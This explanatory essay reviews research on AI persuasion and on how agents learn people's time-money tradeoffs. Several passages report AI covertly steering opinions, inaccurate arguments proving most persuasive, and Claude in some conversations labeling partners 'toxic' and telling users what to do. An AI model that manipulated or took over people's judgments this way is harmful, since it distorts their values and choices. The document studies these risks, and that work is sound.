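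Most experiments on AI influence have measured political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

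AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Randomly recruited people raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had prize money and eight hours of paid preparation. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters raised it by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

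The last study came closer to measuring a personal tradeoff, because people could give real money to Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But someone can donate once after a moving conversation without changing how they later weigh their own spending against other people's needs.

People in these studies had agreed to sit through a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something more like everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

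- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

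### From political opinions to personal tradeoffs

Suppose the dollar value people put on an hour of their time has a standard deviation of $10 and shifts as easily as a political opinion. Eight weeks of covert argument would then shift it by 34 cents, and one open conversation by $3.60. But personal tradeoffs may not shift like political opinions, for several reasons.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may be rare when people want help with recipes or emails. An agent has many more chances to influence its principal because every booking involves money and time. Its principal may also ask for advice, so the open conversation is the better comparison for some decisions. People also hear competing views about policy from parties, friends and the news, but few people try to persuade them how much a free evening is worth.

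On the other hand, people know their own lives better than they know economic policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. A principal who has commuted for ten years may be hard to talk out of hating commuting but easy to influence about a job abroad or a medical treatment they have never faced.

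*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed everyday choices, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but in both cases a language model argued against the participant's first position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

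In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. If that explains why they argued less, an agent may get its way because the person it serves thinks disagreeing is pointless, rather than because its reasons are better. An agent could reduce this effect by changing its recommendation when the person gives a good reason, and saying so.

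Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI led people to make purchases and change their moral stances. According to earlier work reviewed in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), AI can steer consumer decisions without people reliably noticing. People rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation, although a well-timed warning made them less likely to comply.

None of these results shows a lasting change in a tradeoff weight. There is especially little evidence on careers and health, where such a change could matter most. Researchers could adapt the eight-week experiment by giving one group an agent that mentions the benefits of saving time whenever it books something, and another group an agent that mentions the benefits of saving money. They could then ask people what an hour is worth to them in a setting the agents never discussed, and ask again several months after the agents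 stopped mentioning these benefits.

### Value judgments in real Claude conversations

In experiments, researchers decide in advance which way an AI will push, but in ordinary use people may invite the influence themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

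A small model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as those about technical help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, mild means the person occasionally asks for the AI's opinion, moderate means the AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe means the person systematically hands over moral judgment.

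Anthropic gives these rates for value judgments in its account of the study:

| Level | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Mild | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | About 1 in 2,100 |

Moderate and severe cases together make up about 1 in 190 conversations. At that average rate, someone who had three conversations a day would have about six such conversations a year, but the risk depends heavily on the topic. Counting all three kinds of distortion, roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level in the paper (about 9.5% in Anthropic's chart). For software development, the rate was below 1%.

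People usually asked for these verdicts. They wanted to know whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or whether they should leave, and they rarely pushed back on the answer. In the worst cases, Claude labeled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they themselves valued.

These rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would pass whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

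The study found no confirmed case in its main sample of a person's value judgments becoming distorted. This is weak evidence of how often such distortion happens, because the method relied on people recognizing the harm in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted, such as a person who had learned to love betting, might have nothing to regret. The evidence about actions was clearer. In about 0.018% of conversations, people showed signs of having acted against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then said the words didn't feel like their own.

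Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average, but gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of distorted value judgments or actions. Because of those signs, this separate sample seems to contain some cases of distorted values. A company that trained an assistant only on immediate ratings might therefore reward it for taking over judgments that people later wished they had made themselves.

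The model Anthropic uses to score answers in training doesn't seem to give disempowering answers much higher or lower scores than others. Researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then picked the ones that a standard scoring model rated highest. Picking these answers did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be the models, a change in who gave feedback, or people becoming more comfortable sharing personal problems.

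For an agent that has to learn tradeoff weights, the study's main limitation is its definition of distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare people's judgments with their authentic values, meaning broad values of the kind Schwartz describes. This definition covers someone who values kindness and adopts a cruel verdict about a friend, but not someone who has never worked out what an hour is worth, because they have no authentic price to depart from. If Claude helped that person reach $35, when another order of questions would have led to $20, the conversation could count as having no potential for distortion.

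### Influence that a person could accept

If every way of asking can affect the answer, an agent can't promise to leave the preferences of the person it serves unchanged. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and recent experiments support them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when the AI wasn't told to persuade them. Opinions hardly changed in a control group that didn't talk to the AI.

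*Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without instructions to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points. An AI instructed to persuade did not have a detectably larger effect. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 9.1 points.

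Some kinds of influence are still less acceptable than others. An agent that explains a $30 queue-skipping service has to mention either the fee or the saved hour first, but it doesn't have to lie about the length of the queue. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process.

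Accuracy is a useful minimum standard because designers can enforce it to some extent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could both raise and lower belief, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

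Without such a constraint, an argument can be more persuasive but less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. An agent that learned which arguments the person it serves accepts could therefore come to use false ones, even if nobody had designed it to deceive.

But an agent can also steer someone by choosing which accurate things to say. If the person is deciding whether to hire a cleaner, the agent could mention every evening it would free up and never mention the effect on their savings, or do the reverse. The person could check the reasons they were given, but not the ones left out. Reordering the reasons on another day would not reveal the omission, because the same ones would still be missing.

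Accuracy also can't distinguish the cello from sports betting if the agent describes both honestly, but the person's view of the change itself might. Before the change starts, someone may want to come to love the cello and dread coming to love betting, even if they would rate the resulting years equally. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences about change, and suggest that adding them could help identify which influence is legitimate.

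An agent could ask about such preferences before trying to change someone's habits, and the answer would give it better grounds for doing so than a prediction that the person will end up happy. But the answer would depend partly on how the agent asked, and the person might later withdraw it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request gave the assistant permission to encourage healthy eating, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may now refuse her.

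## Acting over a long horizon without a complete set of weights

An agent has to keep booking trips, paying bills and turning down offers while its principal's preferences remain unsettled. Simple arithmetic shows how much the principal can lose this way, and it is also the best argument for giving an agent one set of weights.

### What two prices for an hour can cost

The traveler in the earlier example declines to pay $60 for a direct flight that saves 3 hours, but pays $80 for cleaning that frees 2. Buying the flight and skipping the cleaning would have cost $20 less and saved an hour more. If all hours are alike, the traveler picked the worse combination, whatever an hour is worth to them. An agent that applied the same hourly price to both purchases would never make this choice. At $15 an hour it would buy neither, at $30 only the flight, and at $50 both.

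People pick such combinations when they choose the best option in each decision separately, which psychologists call narrow choice bracketing. Someone who brackets broadly considers the decisions as a group and picks the best combination.

Most students chose a plainly worse combination in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions about gains and losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), repeated the problem in London with real money, where the worse combination meant giving up 10 pence for certain. Of the 53 participants, 28% chose it. Another 45 participants saw the four possible combinations already added up, and none of them chose it. In a US survey with larger, hypothetical amounts, adding up the combinations reduced the share who chose the worse one from 66% to 6%. For a different pair of gambles, the share fell only from 50% to 29%, and the researchers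 could not explain the smaller drop.

Ordinary gambles can also lead to this mistake. Suppose a person takes a sure $460 over a coin flip that pays $1,000 or nothing, giving up $40 on average for safety. The same person refuses a sure loss of $520 and takes a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, although safety would cost only $20 on average there. Like the traveler, this person buys something at a high price and refuses it at a lower one. Together, the two choices leave the person either $460 up or $540 down. The opposite choices would leave them either $480 up or $520 down, which is $20 better either way. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a pair of decisions exists for any narrow bracketer whose dislike of a risk changes when the same sum is added to every outcome.

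Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that about 89% of people bracket narrowly, but their model assumed that everyone has the same attitude to risk and brackets either fully narrowly or fully broadly. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments in which a participant's choices could be inconsistent with either kind of bracketing. Participants invested money, divided it between other people, or shopped for fictitious goods whose value the researchers had set, so that participants' own tastes could not explain the shopping results. Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. Many fitted neither description exactly, but narrow bracketing described 74% of participants best.

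Whether people bracket narrowly or broadly also depends on the problem. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) shows that researchers can tell narrow from broad bracketers only if a person would pay more for the same bundle in one choice than in another. The experimenters tried to exploit such differences by trading with participants. When the differences came from varying the amounts of money, 50.3% of participants bracketed narrowly and 14.6% broadly. When they came from violations of expected utility theory, 13.6% bracketed narrowly and 46.3% broadly. An agent therefore can't label its principal a narrow bracketer once and correct for it in every problem.

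Combining decisions within each domain, such as all travel or all housework, would not be enough either. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the result about gambles to people who combine some decisions and not others. In its model, a person can avoid dominated combinations in general only if the grouping makes no difference to their choices. This favors weights that hold across domains. An agent can use such weights more easily than a person can, because it can review a whole year of spending at once.

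### When the hours are different goods

A pound is worth the same whichever gamble it is won in, but the value of an hour saved may depend on how it would have been spent. Suppose avoiding an hour of scrubbing is worth $45 to the traveler, and an hour less of travel is worth $15. The cleaning saves two hours, so it is worth $90 and costs $80, a gain of $10. The flight saves three hours, so it is worth $45 and costs $60, a loss of $15. An agent that tried to correct the traveler by buying the flight instead of the cleaning would leave them $25 worse off.

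There is some evidence that people resist treating time and money as a single total. Exley and Kessler had participants divide payoffs of time and money between other people. Participants tended to equalize the time or the money separately rather than the overall payoff, and were more likely to equalize time. They may have been bracketing narrowly, or they may have thought that money doesn't make up for lost time. The experiment concerned fairness between others, so it is weaker evidence of how people trade their own hours.

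Separate budgets can have a purpose too. Ellis and Freeman cite a model by Simone Galperti in which budgets for different categories help people resist spending too much now. If a person keeps a small travel budget for this reason, an agent that topped it up from the household account would remove a safeguard.

An agent could test which explanation fits by showing the two combinations together. One costs $60 and includes a direct flight and a Saturday spent cleaning. The other costs $80 and includes a long layover and a free Saturday morning. If the person switches to the first, they had probably been looking at each purchase in isolation. If they stay with the second, they probably value the hours saved on travel and on cleaning differently. The agent should describe these hours and not just give a total, because adding them up treats them as interchangeable.

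### Acting on a range of prices

Suppose the agent still knows only that an hour is worth between $20 and $40. Saving 6 hours is then worth between $120 and $240.

| Cost of saving 6 hours | If an hour is worth $20 | If an hour is worth $40 | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Gain $20 | Gain $140 | Accept |
| $180 | Lose $60 | Gain $60 | Depends on the price |
| $300 | Lose $180 | Lose $60 | Refuse |

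The missing weight affects the decision at $180, but not at $100 or $300. At $180, buying loses $60 if an hour is worth $20, and refusing gives up a $60 gain if an hour is worth $40.

A single $60 mistake is tolerable, but an agent that stores a wrong guess will repeat it. Over 50 such choices, that could cost the person $3,000. Making 50 separate guesses, each with an even chance of being wrong, would cost about $1,500. The average loss is the same in both cases, since the stored guess also has an even chance of costing nothing. But the person might not notice a stored mistake for a long time, because each purchase looks reasonable by itself.

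Asking about a price is also more valuable when many choices depend on it. If every price from $20 to $40 is equally likely, learning the exact price before one $180 purchase is worth $15 on average, and learning it before 50 such purchases is worth $750.

Some questions are not worth asking even though the answer could change what the agent does. If the 6 hours cost $130, the purchase is a mistake only when an hour is worth less than about $21.67. Buying without asking can then lose at most $10, and loses 42 cents on average. So the agent should ask only when:

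average loss avoided per choice × number of choices the answer settles > cost of interrupting

An agent can easily overestimate how many choices one answer settles. An answer about flights may settle the next 50 flight bookings, but the agent shouldn't assume it also settles the choice of cleaner, because AI systems transfer preferences poorly between domains.

### Choosing questions by regret

The $15 figure assumes that every price in the range is equally likely, and an agent may have no basis for that. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed a way of choosing questions that requires only the range. It uses regret, which is how much worse an option is than the best one available at a given price:

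regret of an option = value of the best option − value of this option

Say a person is considering three levels of help at home. The table gives the monthly value of the hours saved minus the cost.

| Plan | Monthly cost | Hours saved | Net value at $20 an hour | Net value at $40 an hour | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaner | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $110 |
| Basic service | $100 | 4 | −$20 | $60 | $50 |
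| Full service | $250 | 9 | −$70 | $110 | $70 |

The method then goes as follows:

1. Find the largest regret that each plan could have at any price in the range. (Here it always occurs at one end.)
2. Provisionally pick the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This is the basic service, which can be at most $50 a month worse than the best plan.
3. If that regret is small enough, stop and act.
4. Otherwise, ask a question whose answer would reduce it, remove the prices that the answer rules out, and start again.

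Full service costs $150 more than basic and saves 5 more hours, which works out to $30 per extra hour. The agent can ask whether the person would pay that. If they say yes, an hour is worth at least $30 to them, and full service is the best plan whatever the exact value. If they say no, the range shrinks to $20–$30, and the lowest worst-case regret falls to $20 a month, which the agent can achieve by choosing either no cleaner or the basic service.

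For a single month the agent could reasonably stop there. For a year, up to $240 is at stake, so it might also ask whether 4 hours are worth at least $100, which is $25 an hour. If the person says yes, the agent should book the basic service. It knows only that an hour is worth between $25 and $30, but that is enough to decide. The same procedure works when several weights are missing. With an additive value model, software can search all the combinations of weights that fit the person's answers.

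Preparing for the worst case makes the method sensitive to where the range ends. If the agent had set the upper limit at $100 an hour to be safe, it would have picked full service before asking anything, even though the person almost certainly doesn't value an hour that highly.

The method also assumes that the person has a price and reports it correctly. But asking about $30 can anchor the answer, like the arbitrary prices that Ariely and colleagues showed to students. And if someone agrees to pay $30 an hour in May and refuses to pay $25 in June, no price fits both answers. The agent should then widen the range or look for a difference between the two cases. It shouldn't discard one of the answers, because that would make the record consistent without making it more accurate.

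### Four policies over one year

A hypothetical year allows a rough comparison of what an agent could do. In it, the person gets 60 offers to save an hour of travel, one at each whole-dollar price from $1 to $60, and 60 similar offers to save an hour of chores.

One policy is to infer a single price for an hour, say $30, and use it everywhere. If an hour is really worth $20 in travel and $40 in chores, the agent accepts ten travel offers that cost too much and refuses nine chore offers that are worth taking. These mistakes cost $100 over the year.

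Another policy is to keep separate local prices, here $20 for travel and $40 for chores. If all hours are really worth $30 and the difference came from narrow bracketing, the agent makes the opposite mistakes, which also cost $100. Since the losses are equal, which policy is better depends on whether the person would stand by the difference in prices.

An agent could also ask whenever the answer would change its action. With a range of $20 to $40 in both domains, it would ask about the 38 offers priced from $21 to $39. At $1 of attention per question, that would cost $38. The total would exceed the $100 mistake only if each interruption cost more than about $2.63. The agent could ask far fewer questions by reusing each answer within its domain, since someone who pays $35 to avoid an hour of chores will presumably pay $28.

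Or the agent could help the person form a weight, using swing weights and a check by a second method, and record the result as open to revision. An hour-long session would cost the person $20 to $40 of their time, about as much as the 38 questions, but it would also give them reasons for the weight. The benefit depends on whether the new weight lasts. For the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study, reconciling their answers only slightly improved agreement between sessions.

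| Policy | Attention | Error | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer one global set | Very little | One wrong weight affects every domain | Few questions to sway the person, but its purchases shape what they get used to |
| Keep separate local ones | Little in familiar domains | Wasteful if the goods are interchangeable, and no guide in a new domain | Can make old habits permanent |
| Ask when the answer would change the action | Grows with the number of close calls | Small if the answers are reliable | Each question can act as an anchor |
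| Help the person form a weight | An hour or more at a time | Small if the weight lasts | Greatest, because the agent chooses the facts, the examples and their order |

An agent can combine these policies by storing local trade-off rates as ranges, acting when both ends of a range favor the same choice, and asking about close calls. It could save the longer conversation for large decisions or answers that keep conflicting. Such conversations could influence the person's preferences, which is a reason not to hold them about everything, even when the person has plenty of time.

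The agent should record each weight with enough context for someone to revise it later. An entry that contains only "$28 an hour" omits where the number came from. A more useful entry would record that an hour of housework was worth $25 to $30 to the person on 3 May, when they chose between two cleaning services, because they wanted Saturdays free. It would also list events that should prompt the agent to reconsider the weight, such as a new job or a canceled booking. The person should be able to read and change the entry. But if the person has committed to one of two options that were on a par, the agent should wait for new facts before raising the choice again.

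### What an interruption costs

A skeptic can object that this reasoning is circular. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the agent has to weigh the person's attention against their money, and it doesn't have that weight either.

The agent can also treat this weight as a range. Suppose an interruption costs the person between 50 cents and $10, depending on how much they hate losing their train of thought. Asking about the $180 purchase gains $15 on average, which is more than the highest cost in the range, so the agent should ask. Asking about the $130 purchase gains 42 cents, which is less than the lowest cost, so it should not ask.

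The cost of asking affects the decision when the person could pay $30 to skip a one-hour queue and asking gains $2.50 on average. The agent could waste up to $7.50 by asking, or forgo up to $2 by not asking. Under the regret rule, it should decide without asking. A mistake about whether to ask is small here, so the agent doesn't have to settle how to decide whether to ask the person if they want to be asked.

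A person can also set a limit, such as three questions a week, without saying how much they mind being asked. The agent would then save its questions for the choices with the most at stake.

The objection is stronger for goods that are hard to price. If attending a sister's birthday could be worth anywhere from $50 to $5,000, almost every decision about it is a close call. And if the agent has one question left this week, it can't decide whether to ask about a $60 purchase or a possible side effect of a new medicine without some idea of how their importance compares. A fixed rule can help, such as always asking before changing a treatment or canceling a family visit. Such a rule is still a crude weight, since it always ranks some interests above saving the person's attention. But the person can see and change it more easily than a number inside a model.

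### What developers and users expect

Developers have started to publish rules that bear on these choices, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Spec covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of someone's preferences.

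Giving instructions priority keeps an agent from overruling people with a weight it inferred. If the person says to book the cheapest flight, the agent shouldn't pay $60 more because it has calculated that their time is worth $30 an hour. But most instructions don't include a price. "Book me a flight to Denver" leaves the agent to decide how much to pay for a shorter trip, and a price it remembers from a decision about housework may not apply.

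Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The $180 purchase is one of those difficult cases, even though it is ordinary. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the updated Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

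In its constitution for Claude, a set of principles meant to guide the model's behavior, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's deeper goals and unstated standards along with their immediate request, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own life. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. These principles let an agent infer more about what someone wants, and give it a reason to check whether they would accept the inference. But the same principles could support either buying the $180 service or asking first.

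How much users want an AI to do varies by domain. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 US adults rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. These averages can hide disagreement within a domain. In personal finance, 18.7% of responses were for no automation and 17.0% were for complete automation, so an agent that aimed for the middle would suit neither group.

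Respondents' general wish to keep oversight or the final say fits a policy of asking before important commitments. One respondent wanted an AI to arrange appointments but get approval before confirming them. Yet when respondents described in their own words how an AI should do a task, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly left review, approval or the final say to the human. Others may have taken it for granted, since the question didn't mention approval. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and respondents might feel differently if they had to answer approval requests regularly.

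Users might not tolerate many questions from an agent. The median respondent would pay $5 a month for an automated version of a task. If each question takes $1 worth of attention, the 38 questions in the invented year come to more than $3 a month, over half of what that respondent would pay.

Respondents who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation, even after the researchers adjusted for trust and expected savings. Someone who enjoys cooking may see an hour less in the kitchen as a loss, so saving that hour would have a negative value, which a range of $20 to $40 excludes. An agent should find out whether the person wants to be spared the hour before asking what it is worth.
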